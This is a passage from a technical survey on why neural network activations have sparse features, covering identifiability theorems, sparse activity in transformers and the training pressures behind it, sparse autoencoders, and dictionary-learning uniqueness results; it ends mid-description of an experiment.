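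*Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2024) uses an abstract model to work out when data should have rare features. The model places possible inputs on a grid and marks some of them at random as valid. Neighbouring valid inputs belong to the same cluster, which represents inputs that call for the same behaviour, such as writing Python or playing chess. When valid inputs are scarce, they form many separate clusters. Each input belongs to only one, so membership of any particular cluster is a sparse feature. Above a critical density, a single cluster contains most of the valid inputs, and Brill expects much less sparsity. Even below that density, the variables that describe an input's position within its cluster can all be active together. The model contains no real text, so it can't show which case applies to language, but it shows that data can have a lot of structure without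 having many rare features.

### What a prediction task rewards

Training on next-token prediction favors a feature only to the extent that it improves predictions. Suppose a topic is present in one token in 1,000, and recognizing it lowers the loss on each of those tokens by one bit. The average reduction is then 0.001 bits per token. If recognizing a person's name lowers the loss by ten bits but matters for only one token in ten million, the average reduction is 0.000001 bits, a thousand times less. In the toy models Guo and colleagues trained, the rarest features were the last to get a direction, and a language model may likewise fail to represent many rare features.

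The task also determines which variables matter. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs gains little by representing the colour of the sofa they are sitting on. But almost any property of a text can affect its next word, so Brill suggests that training on varied text gives an all-purpose representation. As some evidence for this, Brill cites Gurnee and colleagues, who found neurons in the Pythia language models that respond to French text, to code in the Go programming language, or to documents from the US Patent Office. These neurons emerged from next-token prediction, without topic labels.

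The loss affects a middle layer only indirectly. The layer has to preserve a feature only if a later layer uses it and can't get it another way, for example by recomputing it from earlier tokens. The final layer is easier to analyse because the prediction depends only on its activations.

### What training on labels can recover

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, a classifier's activations are a linear function of the variables that produced its data. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. Its average is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones.

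In their theorem, each input comes from a hidden list *u* of *d* variables. The list has length 1, so it is a point on a sphere. Each class *c* has its own point v_c on the sphere, and the inputs of that class come from points near it, with a probability density proportional to

e^(κ v_c·u)

where κ sets how tightly the class clusters around v_c. A generator then turns *u* into an input, such as an image. The generator can be highly nonlinear, but it never turns two different lists into the same input.

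The network computes *d* activations *h* from the input and gives class *c* a probability proportional to e^(w_c·h), where w_c is a list of weights. If the classes are equally common, the true probability of class *c* is proportional to e^(κ v_c·u). A network that matches the true probabilities also matches the ratio between the probabilities of any two classes *a* and *b*. Taking the logarithm of that ratio gives

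(w_a − w_b)·h = κ (v_a − v_b)·u

If there are enough classes and their points are spread out in all directions, these equations can hold only if *h* is a fixed linear function of *u*. The network must therefore undo the nonlinear generator, even though it is trained only on inputs and class labels.

Reizinger and colleagues first proved this for a task in which every training sample has its own label, then extended it to ordinary class labels. In experiments on artificial data that met their assumptions, trained networks recovered the hidden variables up to a linear map. Networks trained on simple classification tasks did the same on DisLib, a benchmark with known factors of variation. The researchers could also use a linear map to read stand-ins for such factors from the activations of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The ImageNet result is weaker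 evidence that activations are sums of feature directions, because a linear map can sometimes read a property from activations that aren't.

The inheritance argument also gets limited support from the theorem because the theorem's hidden variables are dense. A typical point on a unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions has almost all nonzero coordinates, with sizes of about 0.03. The theorem requires as many activations as hidden variables. With fewer, the network couldn't match all the ratios between classes, and the equations would no longer determine *h*. Finally, the theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

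Klindt and colleagues propose interpreting networks by combining the theorem with compressed sensing. The theorem would explain why features add up linearly, and compressed sensing would explain how to recover sparse features from fewer dimensions. They acknowledge that the two parts make incompatible assumptions, since the theorem requires dense variables and as many dimensions as variables. Neither result therefore proves that a network will represent many sparse variables in fewer dimensions, which is the case that matters for superposition.

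Recovery up to a linear map also leaves the choice of axes open. If *h* is a linear function of *u*, it is a linear function of any rotated version of *u* as well, so the theorem can't pick out the sparse variables among their mixtures. (A later section covers when sparsity itself can do so.)

A language model's final step has the same form as the classifier's, with tokens in place of classes. If the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' true probabilities is a weighted sum of features, a model that predicts perfectly must represent that sum linearly in its final activations. But in real text these log-ratios may not be simple sums of features, and the reasoning doesn't apply to earlier layers.

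### Evidence that features add up

Elhage and colleagues give reasons to expect linear representations in all layers. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its incoming activations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out, in a single step, a feature that has its own direction. With most nonlinear representations, a network would need several layers to use a feature.

Klindt and colleagues tested whether activations for separate objects add up in a vision transformer, a network for images. They generated images of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together, then added the activations for the first two. The sum closely resembled the activations for the combined image. Across ten such examples, the similarity was significantly above the baseline in the activations but not in the raw pixels. Ten examples from one network are modest evidence, but the comparison with pixels shows that the additivity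 came from the network rather than the images.

Word embeddings provide older and more detailed evidence. An embedding method gives each word one vector, whatever the word means in a particular sentence. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what this does to a word such as "tie", which can mean an article of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. They showed that, under a simple model of text, its vector is approximately

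v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(clothing sense) + α₂ v(match sense) + α₃ v(physical sense)

where each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. If 70% of the uses refer to clothing, for instance, α₁ is 0.7.

Arora and colleagues model text using a hidden vector *c* that represents what a passage is about. Words appear with probability proportional to e^(c·v), where *v* is the word's vector. In this model, a word's vector is a fixed linear map applied to the average of the vectors of the words around it. For "tie", that average covers all the word's senses, so its vector is a weighted sum of the vectors for those senses. When they used this method to predict the vectors of held-out words from their contexts, the average cosine similarity to the real vectors was 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. Without the linear map, it was about 0.58.

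They also made artificial ambiguous words by merging random pairs of words into one, and compared the resulting vectors with the predicted sums. For GloVe, a common method, the similarity was 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000. The prediction is good but approximate, and it gets worse when a large part of the vocabulary is ambiguous.

To find senses without labelled text, Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to the word vectors, using about 2,000 dictionary elements and at most five per word. They called these elements "atoms of discourse" because each tends to correspond to a topic. A clothing atom, for example, can contribute to "tie", "shoe" and "jacket". According to *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017), they reported that the atoms captured the senses of English words about as well as a competent non-native speaker would, and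 significantly better than clustering methods. Elhage and colleagues call this work the earliest reference they know of to superposition in artificial neural networks.

The result supports the linear picture, but it describes a different kind of sum. The vector for "tie" combines all the word's senses because the same vector is used in every sentence, although usually only one sense is active in any given sentence. Its weights reflect how often each sense occurs across the corpus, whereas the entries of *x* represent what is present in one input. Arora and colleagues chose the limit of five atoms themselves, so it doesn't measure how sparse words are. Closer to the inheritance argument, their experiments suggested that the hidden vector at a typical place in a text combines only about three or four atoms, though they left the implications for analysing text to later work.

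Some information can't be represented as a sum of simple features. An image of a blue triangle and a red square has the same colours and shapes as an image of a blue square and a red triangle, so adding the directions for "blue", "red", "triangle" and "square" gives the same activations for both images. Klindt and colleagues list this binding problem among the open questions for their framework. They also note that variables such as an object's pose may need curved sets of activations, since rotating an object far enough returns it to its original orientation. The linear picture may therefore hold for many of a network's features but not all.

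### Why the activations look dense

In the earlier example of 1,000 features in 100 units, every unit was dense and nearly Gaussian even though *x* was sparse. Some directions in a layer like this are still less Gaussian than others.

Suppose the features' directions in that example are random unit vectors. The activations then have a kurtosis of about 0.6 along an arbitrary direction. (The earlier figure of 0.2 assumed weights of equal size.) Along one feature's direction, the kurtosis is about 2, because that feature's rare contributions are large compared with the interference from the others. This difference makes it possible to find the feature's direction.

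The difference nearly disappears if the number of features rises to 10,000 while *p* stays at 0.005. The kurtosis is then about 0.06 along an arbitrary direction and 0.08 along a feature's direction. Each feature is as rare as before, but an average of 50 are now active at once in a layer of 100 units. Activations can thus come from very sparse features and still be almost indistinguishable from Gaussian noise. Inherited sparsity is detectable only if the number of features active at once is small compared with the layer's width.

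Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, compared real activations with Gaussian noise. They fitted a sparse code with an L1 penalty of weight λ, then divided the final loss by λ times the average size of the largest coefficient. This score equals the number of active elements if the code rebuilds the activations perfectly and all active coefficients are equal. On artificial data with known features, the score matched the true number of active features up to about 20, then levelled off. In these experiments, the method could also get worse when features far outnumbered dimensions, because the data began to look Gaussian.

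The token embeddings of several language models, including BERT and GPT-2, scored much lower than Gaussian noise. Deng and colleagues also found every layer of four BERT models sparse by this measure when they tested the models on summaries of Wikipedia articles. The embeddings were the sparsest. Sparsity fell in the middle layers and rose again near the end, perhaps because the middle layers detect many features while the last layers keep only those needed for the prediction.

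These results agree with the inheritance argument, but a standard Gaussian is a weak comparison. It varies equally in every direction, so activations that vary mostly in a few directions could get a lower score without containing any rare features. We also can't tell from the scores whether training produced the sparsity, because a network with random weights can inherit sparsity from its inputs too.

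### Three codes for the same sixteen items

The claim that rare variables produce the data has a more basic problem, because the answer depends on which features one chooses. In the earlier example of four shapes in four colours, the three codes give quite different answers about how sparse the items are, if all sixteen are equally common:

| Code | Units | Active units per item | Share of items that activate each unit |
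|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per item | 16 | 1 | 1/16 |
| One unit per shape and one per colour | 8 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Four on-or-off units | 4 | 2 on average | 1/2 |

All three codes identify every item exactly, but the frequency of the items' features is 1/16, 1/4 or 1/2, depending on the code.

Giving each input its own feature always produces the sparsest possible code. With a million inputs, one can define a million features, each active on a single input, even if the inputs are random noise. If the column of *W* for each feature is the network's activations on that feature's input, then h = Wx holds exactly, and *x* has a single nonzero entry. Any network's activations can therefore be written as a sparse sum of some set of features, so the existence of such a sum explains nothing by itself.

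A sparsity penalty can even favour the trivial code. Suppose that each shape and each colour has a direction of length 1, that all eight directions are at right angles, and that the activations for a red triangle are the sum of "red" and "triangle". If the dictionary elements are the shape and colour directions, the L1 penalty is 2λ. An element that points at "red triangle" needs only one coefficient, of size 1.41, so its penalty is 1.41λ. A dictionary with 16 elements therefore has a lower loss if it gives each item its own element, even though the activations are sums of shape and colour directions. A dictionary with eight elements is too small to give each of the 16 items its own element.

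### Standards other than sparsity

One way to rule out the trivial code is to prefer a short description, counting the dictionary as well as the codes. All three codes take four bits to pick one of sixteen equally likely items, so only their dictionaries differ in size. A dictionary with one element per item needs 16 directions, and one with an element per shape and per colour needs eight. With 100 shapes and 100 colours, they would need 10,000 and 200. The shorter dictionary is accurate only if the activations are the sum of a shape part and a colour part. If each combination had its own unrelated direction, eight elements would leave large errors. The four-unit code is shorter still, but it can rebuild the activations only if the four shapes form a parallelogram in activation space and the four colours do too, and in the example with right angles neither set does.

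A dictionary of shapes and colours can also predict new cases. If the activations for shape and colour add, the activations for a red triangle equal those for a red square plus those for a blue triangle minus those for a blue square, even if the dictionary was fitted without red triangles. A dictionary with one element per item can't make this prediction. Klindt and colleagues illustrated this in their vision network by adding the activations for an elephant and a pink ball and subtracting those for a ball, which gave approximately the activations for a pink elephant.

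Another standard is whether people can understand the features. Klindt and colleagues assume that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture, so a neuron for elephants should score better than one for elephants and balls. Researchers can measure this by adding an unrelated word to a list of words that activate a unit and asking people to find it. Klindt and colleagues cite work by Faruqui and colleagues in which people found the odd word 57% of the time with ordinary word embeddings and 71% with sparse versions. But the right answer can depend on context. In "apple, orange, android", the odd word is "android" if the list is about fruit and "orange" if it is about operating systems.

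Usefulness to the network is the standard for features most relevant to the inheritance argument. Elhage and colleagues appeal to it when they define features as properties that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Brill objects that this definition assumes features are useful without explaining why. In Brill's model, features ultimately reflect clusters of inputs that share a rule for the correct output. A separate feature for every input would usually be wasteful, because the network couldn't apply it to new inputs from the same cluster.

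A shorter dictionary isn't always more useful, though. If each image contains a single object, eight shape and colour features are enough to identify it. If an image contains two objects and the network has to give the colour of the triangle, those eight features can't distinguish a blue triangle beside a red square from a red triangle beside a blue square. Features for combinations such as "blue triangle" can, and each is rarer than the shape or colour alone. The sparsity of a data set's features can therefore depend on the task, even when the individual objects stay the same.

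## Training pressures that produce sparse units without a sparsity penalty

Individual units can be dense even if activations inherit sparse features from the data, as in the layer of 100 units that were active on nearly every input. But in some networks trained without any penalty on activity, the units themselves become sparse. The training process seems to be part of the cause, which makes it an alternative to the data as an explanation for sparsity.

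### Lazy neurons

Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted the active units in the feedforward layers of ReLU transformers. Their main example was T5-Base, a language model with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, each with 3,072 feedforward units, which they trained to fill in missing stretches of web text. About half the units were active before training, since random weights give positive and negative sums equally often. After training, an average of 2.7% were active, with 12.0% in the densest layer and 1.1% in the sparsest. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs ended at 6.3%.

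An average activity of 2.7% could come from a few units that are always on and many that never are. To check, Li and colleagues ran a trained T5 on about 410,000 tokens and measured how often each unit in the first encoder layer was active. A few were active on about half the tokens, 93.5% were active on less than a tenth of them, and every unit was active at least once. Activity in this layer is therefore sparse both across units and across tokens. Wider layers had a smaller share of active units but a larger number of them.

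Li and colleagues then tested whether the sparsity came from the structure of natural data by training vision transformers on randomized data. In one experiment they replaced the labels of the photographs with random ones, and in another they replaced the photographs with random pixels. In both cases, every layer had fewer than 10% of its units active. In a third experiment they combined random pixels with random labels and never showed the network the same example twice. Some middle layers then had 10–20% of their units active, which is denser than with real data but far below the initial 50%.

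These experiments show that sparse units don't require sparse features in the data, but they are weaker evidence about why T5's units become sparse on text. A network that memorises random labels has to treat each image as a separate fact, and units that respond to only a few images are useful for that. In the third experiment the labels are unpredictable, so the best possible output is the same for every input. Units that respond to the input can only add error, so silencing them lowers the loss. With text, the input does help the network predict the output.

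### The first steps of training

Li and colleagues suggested that the early steps of training push units towards silence whatever the data. Their argument concerns a network whose output is a sum over the units of its last hidden layer,

o = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the input to unit *j*'s ReLU and vⱼ is the unit's list of output weights. With the squared error ½|o − y|², the slope of the loss with respect to an active unit's pᵢ is

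|vᵢ|²pᵢ + Σ over j ≠ i of (vᵢ·vⱼ) ReLU(pⱼ) − vᵢ·y

At the start of training, the output weights are random, average zero and are independent of the target *y*. The second and third terms therefore average to zero, and the first is always positive. Gradient descent then tends to lower every active unit, because a unit with random output weights mostly adds error to the output. Li and colleagues proved a similar result for cross-entropy.

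The slope shrinks as pᵢ approaches zero, so by itself it would weaken a unit without switching it off. But a unit's weights and bias are the same for all inputs. Suppose a unit has pᵢ = 2 on one input and 0.1 on another. If the gradient from the first input lowers the unit's bias by 0.2, pᵢ falls to 1.8 on that input and to −0.1 on the other, where the unit becomes silent. A unit receives no gradient from an input on which it is silent.

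The theorem covers only the start of training, since the output weights come to depend on the targets after the first updates. In T5, the share of active units fell early and then stayed roughly stable. This is consistent with a pressure toward sparsity early in training, but doesn't explain why the units stay sparse.

### Weight decay limits the units a network uses

Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, multiplying a unit's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, a unit with input weight 4 and output weight 1 computes the same function as one with weights 2 and 2. If the penalty is half the sum of squares, it equals ½(16 + 1) = 8.5 for the first pair and ½(4 + 4) = 4 for the second.

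The cheapest version of a unit always has input and output weights of equal length, and its cost is the product of the two lengths, here 4 × 1 = 4. If the penalty leaves out the biases, weight decay of strength λ therefore has the same minimum as

λ Σ_k |a_k| |w_k|

This is an L1 penalty on the strengths of the units. Its slope is the same at every strength, so a unit that lowers the loss too little ends at exactly zero, like a small coefficient in sparse coding. A squared penalty alone would hardly affect a weak unit, because its slope vanishes near zero. The L1 penalty is the same for one unit of strength 1 as for two identical units of strength 0.5, so it limits total strength and only tends to limit the number of units. The derivation also needs an activation function for which scaling the input scales the output by the same factor, which is true of the ReLU but not exactly true of smooth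 alternatives.

Weight decay doesn't penalize activations. A unit that is active on every input gets the same penalty as one with the same weights that is active on one input in 100, so weight decay can leave a network with a few dense units.

It can even work against units for rare features. Suppose a unit of strength *s* reproduces a feature that is present with probability *p* and then takes a value between 0 and 1. The average cost is

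pI(1 − s)²/3 + λs

where *I* is again the feature's importance. The unit survives only if pI exceeds 1.5λ. With I = 1 and λ = 0.001, the best strength is 0.9985 for a feature that is always present, 0.7 for one with p = 0.005, and zero for one with *p* below 0.0015. Unlike the L1 penalty on activations, weight decay charges for the unit all the time, although the unit is useful only when its feature is present.

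### Noise favours units that are usually off

Adding noise to the training inputs can directly reduce the number of units active on each input. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, trained a network with one layer of ReLU units to reconstruct images from copies with added Gaussian noise. They did not penalize activity, but with enough noise each input activated only a small share of the 10,000 units, and this share fell as the noise increased.

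The ReLU accounts for most of this. Suppose that the noise reaching a unit, after its input weights, has a standard deviation of 1, and let *z* be the unit's input without noise. The noise then adds the following mean squared error to the unit's output:

| Input to the ReLU without noise, *z* | Error that the noise adds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.075 |
| −3 | 0.0002 |

An active unit passes on nearly all the noise in its input, while a unit far below its threshold blocks it. The error is about the same whether an active unit's value is 3 or 30, so noise acts more like a fixed penalty on each active unit than like an L1 penalty, which grows with the activation. Each unit should therefore stay well below its threshold by default and rise far above it when needed. Scaling up the input weights doesn't help, because it amplifies the noise as much as the signal.

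A further term grows when two active units have similar input weights, because the same noise shifts both and their errors add up instead of partly cancelling. Bricken and colleagues argue that this pushes units to specialise in different parts of the data. In networks trained on image pixels, the units' weights came to resemble the receptive fields found with sparse coding and the round receptive fields of cells in the retina.

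Earlier work had approximated the effect of small noise as a penalty on how sharply the output changes with the input. Bricken and colleagues report that this penalty alone produced neither sparse units nor such receptive fields, presumably because the approximation leaves out what happens when noise carries a unit across its threshold. Noise generally produced sparsity with the ReLU and two other activation functions that flatten only on the negative side, but not with functions that flatten on both sides, where strongly positive inputs block noise just as strongly negative ones do.

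They also trained small GPT-2 language models with three blocks on Wikipedia text, injecting noise before each feedforward layer. At one noise level, after they removed the noise, 6% of units were active in the first layer, 2% in the second and 13% in the third, compared with 17%, 18% and 30% in models trained without noise. Performance did not drop significantly. No units were "dead", or permanently silent, so the layers hadn't shrunk to a few dense units. In AlexNet, an older image network, noise did produce dead units, and accuracy on new images dropped from 82% to about 62% even after they removed the noise.

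Bricken and colleagues added this noise on purpose, and they concluded from their noise-free models that networks don't typically become sparse by themselves. Even so, only 17–30% of units were active in their noise-free GPT-2 models, well below the 50% of a random start. Noise can explain sparse units in ordinary training only if the network has a natural source of it, and interference is one candidate. A unit that reads one feature from a layer in superposition also picks up small contributions from many others, and a negative bias blocks them, as in the monosemantic networks of Jermyn and colleagues. If this is what happens, sparse units result partly from rare features sharing dimensions, so the training and data explanations aren't independent. Bricken and colleagues didn't test whether interference has this effect.

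### Large steps act like noise in the labels

Ordinary training does contain another kind of noise, because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a few examples instead of the whole data set. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, start from an exact equivalence for the squared error. An update on one of *n* examples is the same as an update on the whole data set with the labels altered so that the chosen example's error is *n* times larger and every other example's error is zero. SGD is thus full-batch training with random label noise whose size is proportional to the network's current errors.

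With small steps, the errors shrink and the noise disappears with them, but large steps can make the weights bounce from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, so the loss stops falling and the noise persists. An example changes a unit's input weights only if it activates the unit, and the change is proportional to the unit's output weight. The change in the output weight is proportional to the unit's activation. The noise therefore acts more like multiplying the weights by random factors than like adding random amounts to them, and repeated random multiplication tends to shrink a number. For example, a weight multiplied by 1.5 and then by 0.5 ends at 0.75 of its original value, although the two factors average 1. Gradients restore the weights needed to fit the data, and the others drift towards zero.

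Earlier work proved a version of this for diagonal linear networks, a simple model in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights. For networks with ReLU units, Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise favours units active on as few training examples as possible. Unlike weight decay, this pressure depends on how often a unit is active.

They tested the conjecture without weight decay, so that it couldn't contribute to the sparsity. In DenseNet-100, an image classifier, their sparsity score near the end of the network (lower is sparser) was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with large ones. On CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, the error on new images was 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. They left open whether the sparsity causes the improvement. In diagonal linear networks, full-batch training with large steps did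 not in general find the sparsest solution, so both large steps and the noise from random batches seem necessary.

The score counts units whose activations correlate at 0.95 or more as a single unit, so a layer in which many units become copies of each other would get a lower score even with the same share of active units. In a two-layer ReLU network with 100 units, trained on 12 data points, however, the researchers traced the simplification to zero activations.

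*Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports sparse activation patterns in direct experiments with label noise. The settings ranged from a single unit trained on random labels to ResNet20, an image classifier, trained with label smoothing. Label smoothing moves a little of each target's probability to the wrong classes. The type of noise made little difference, but very noisy data could ruin the network. None of these step-size and label-noise experiments involved a language model, so how much this mechanism contributes to the silence of T5's units is unknown.

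### Mixed units when there is room for every feature

A sparse unit can represent more than one feature. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte et al. showed that units can come to represent several features even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own, and called this incidental polysemanticity.

They used a toy model like that of Elhage and colleagues, with *n* features, at least as many units *m*, and an L1 penalty on the activations. Each input contains one feature. Leaving aside interference and a constant factor, the weight connecting feature *i* to unit *k* changes at the rate

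(1 − |Wᵢ|²)Wᵢₖ − λ sign(Wᵢₖ)

The first term is proportional to the weight, whereas the penalty removes the same amount from every weight. Weights above λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²) therefore grow and those below it shrink. With λ = 0.01 and |Wᵢ|² = 0.9, this threshold is 0.1. It rises as the feature's direction approaches length 1, until only one unit is left. The remaining unit is usually the one that had the largest weight at the start.

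In a layer of m units, any two features start with the same winning unit with probability 1/m. In half of those cases, the two weights have opposite signs. The features then form an opposed pair, which training does not split because the features never occur together here and so sharing a unit adds no loss. If the signs are the same, interference drives one feature out of the unit. The expected number of mixed units for n features is therefore about n²/(4m). With 256 features, that is 64 mixed units in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte et al. found that trained networks closely matched this estimate across that range. Widening the layer is an inefficient way to avoid mixed units, because the expected number falls to one only at about 16,000 units.

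The assumption that features never occur together probably matters. If they sometimes did, an opposed pair of features would cause some error, and longer training might separate them. The model also uses an explicit penalty, although Lecomte et al. report that noise in the units can have the same effect. Bereska and Gavves mention a related hypothesis that noise such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, can lead a network to store features redundantly. A mixed unit is therefore weak evidence that a layer has run out of dimensions.

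### Sparse units and sparse directions

Noise and large steps can make a unit rarely active because the ReLU gives each unit's axis a special role. In a transformer's residual stream, no such function acts on each number separately, so the stream can be rotated, like the word embeddings described earlier, without changing the network's output. The rotation also leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged, along with the distribution of Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction. Weight decay and this kind of noise therefore don't push the stream toward sparse coordinates, and still less toward sparse feature directions.

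The stream's coordinates can nevertheless be uneven. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied the final activations of Qwen2.5 and Llama models on the last token of a prompt. They measured the share of total energy (the sum of squares) held by the largest 10% of coordinates. This share was higher for harder problems, longer prompts, and prompts that contradicted what the model had learned. The trend was clear across data sets but noisy for single examples, and much weaker in the middle layers.

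A small transformer trained on synthetic facts, without a sparsity term in its loss, showed a similar difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Its activations became more concentrated early in training, then spread out again as it mastered the facts, so training doesn't always make activations sparser.

Their measure doesn't count active units or features. In a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, which has no sparse structure, the largest 10% of entries hold about 44% of the energy, so only the excess over that is informative. Rotating the stream would also change the score without changing which features are present. A measure that tolerates small values is still useful for current models, because Llama and Qwen use smooth activation functions whose outputs are almost never exactly zero. Li and colleagues' counts of zeros apply to an older type of network, and even for their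 vision transformer they had to replace the usual smooth function with a ReLU.

When a feedforward layer's units are sparse, its contribution to the residual stream has sparse structure. The layer adds the sum of its active units' output directions, each multiplied by the unit's activation. In T5-Base, about 83 of a layer's 3,072 units are active on average, so each layer adds a combination of about 83 directions from a set of 3,072. The set is overcomplete because the stream has 768 dimensions. All of this would be true even if the units' sparsity came entirely from training. A dictionary fitted to the layer's contribution alone could therefore find the units' output directions, whether or not they correspond to features.

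By the end of the 12 encoder layers, about 1,000 active units have written to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, as have the attention layers. A sum of so many unrelated directions would look nearly Gaussian. If the stream can be described with far fewer active directions, many units must be writing to the same ones, and the sparsity of the units doesn't explain why.

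## Recovering sparse features with a penalty on a second code

Researchers use dictionary learning to test whether a layer's activations can be described with few active directions, by fitting such a description and seeing how well it works. The method combines both kinds of sparsity. It assumes that the features behind the activations are rare, and it forces a second code, *z*, to be sparse in the hope that each of its units will match one feature. It does not change the network under study. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) treats the rarity of features as a further hypothesis beyond linearity, since activations could be sums of feature directions even if many features were active at once.

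### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activations *h* into the code *z*, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from the code:

z = ReLU(E(h − c) + b)

h′ = Dz + c

The columns of *D* are the dictionary elements, which many papers call latents. The matrix *E* has one row for each element, *b* gives each element its own threshold, and *c* is a constant that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. In the L1 version, training minimises

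|h − h′|² + λ Σₖ zₖ

The penalty needs no absolute values because the ReLU keeps the code from going negative. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, kept every element at the same length, as an L1 penalty requires. They also left out *c* and used the same matrix to encode and decode, so that E = Dᵀ. The encoder is then ReLU(Dᵀh + b), which is how the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues read their features back.

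Sparse coding finds each code with an inner loop, whereas the SAE's encoder computes it in a single step. This matters when features overlap. Suppose three features in two dimensions have directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, and the SAE has found all three. If only the first is active, with value 2, the products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU leaves the correct code (2, 0, 0). If the first two are both active with value 1, the products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the SAE reconstructs the activations at half their correct size. An inner loop would find (1, 1, 0). Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this code, but it would make the code for every input with one active feature twice as large as it should be.

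Other versions replace the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest values in the code, sets the rest to zero and minimises only the reconstruction error. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so one input can use more elements than another as long as the average is *k*. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, with a separate penalty to control how many values pass. None of the three penalises the size of an active value, so they avoid the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes in both SAEs and sparse coding. Researchers still have to choose how many elements should be active.

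### When only one dictionary fits

A sparse code that rebuilds the activations would mean little if many different dictionaries could do it equally well. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out when there is only one, apart from the order of the elements and their scale. (Order and scale are always free, because doubling an element and halving its coefficient changes nothing.)

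Suppose each input has at most *k* active features. The spark condition on the feature directions is that no two different lists *x* with at most *k* nonzero entries give the same activations. This holds when any 2*k* of the directions are linearly independent, so the layer needs at least 2*k* dimensions, however many features there are. Almost every choice of directions meets the condition if the layer has at least that many dimensions.

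The case k = 1 shows why sparsity determines the dictionary. Every input then lies on one of *n* lines through the origin, one line per feature. A dictionary that reconstructs each input from a single element must have an element along every line, and one example of each feature is enough to find the lines. With k = 2, inputs that contain "French" and "dog" span a plane, as do inputs that contain "French" and "legal text". The two planes meet along the direction for "French".

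The same idea works for larger *k*, but the guarantee requires a great many samples. A rival dictionary has as many combinations of *k* elements as the true one, and could fit a few samples by using a different combination for each. Hillar and Sommer rule this out by taking so many samples from each true combination that several must fall into the same rival combination. When the active features have random values, *k* + 1 samples from every combination are enough. With 1,000 features and five active in each sample, there are about 8 trillion combinations, so the theorem requires about 50 trillion samples.

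Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, weakened these requirements by showing that only some combinations need to occur. For these 1,000 features, as few as 1,000 combinations are enough, though the guarantee still requires an enormous number of samples from each. They also showed that, with noise, the error in the recovered directions grows at most in proportion to the noise. The bound on the error in the codes gets worse when small groups of directions are close to dependent, and this is the precise sense in which directions must not overlap too much.

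The recovery guarantee also covers dictionaries with more elements than there are true features, which matters because nobody knows how many features a language model has. Suppose each of the 1,000 features occurs in five combinations. A dictionary with 1,100 elements is guaranteed to contain at least 600 of the true directions, but one with 1,250 elements is not guaranteed to contain any. The dictionary size needs some upper limit, because otherwise a trivial code could use one element per input.

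These theorems describe what follows from finding a sparse code that fits, but they don't show that gradient descent on an SAE will find one. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore defines full recovery in terms of the SAE's own loss. The solution with the lowest loss must recover each feature in its own element, though the elements can be in any order and some can be unused. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that an algorithm that adapts the SAE's biases can recover all the features under a particular statistical model of the activations.

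### Features that never occur apart

Garfinkle and Hillar's condition on which combinations must occur also explains a limit that more data cannot remove. For each feature, the combinations that contain it must have only that feature in common. Garfinkle and Hillar call this the singleton intersection property.

Two features that always occur together violate this condition. Every plane or larger space that contains the first direction also contains the second, so the spaces meet in a plane instead of a line. Any two directions that span this plane rebuild the inputs with the same number of active elements, so sparsity alone can't identify the original pair, even with unlimited data.

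The property also fails if only one of the two features depends on the other. For example, "lion" starts with L, but so do many other words. As with "red triangle" earlier, the L1 penalty is lower when one element combines both directions than when two elements represent them separately. The SAE then has an element for "starts with L" that doesn't activate on "lion". *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses this example to describe an effect called feature absorption. A researcher who relied on the element to detect words that start with L would find exceptions that look arbitrary.

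### Recovery when the true features are known

Isely, Hillar and Sommer (2010), in *Deciphering subsampled data*, asked whether a brain area could recover a sparse code that reaches it compressed into few axons, without knowing how the wiring mixes the signals. To imitate this, they built 256-pixel image patches, each from exactly eight elements of a known basis, compressed each patch to 128 numbers with a random matrix, and ran sparse coding on the compressed numbers alone.

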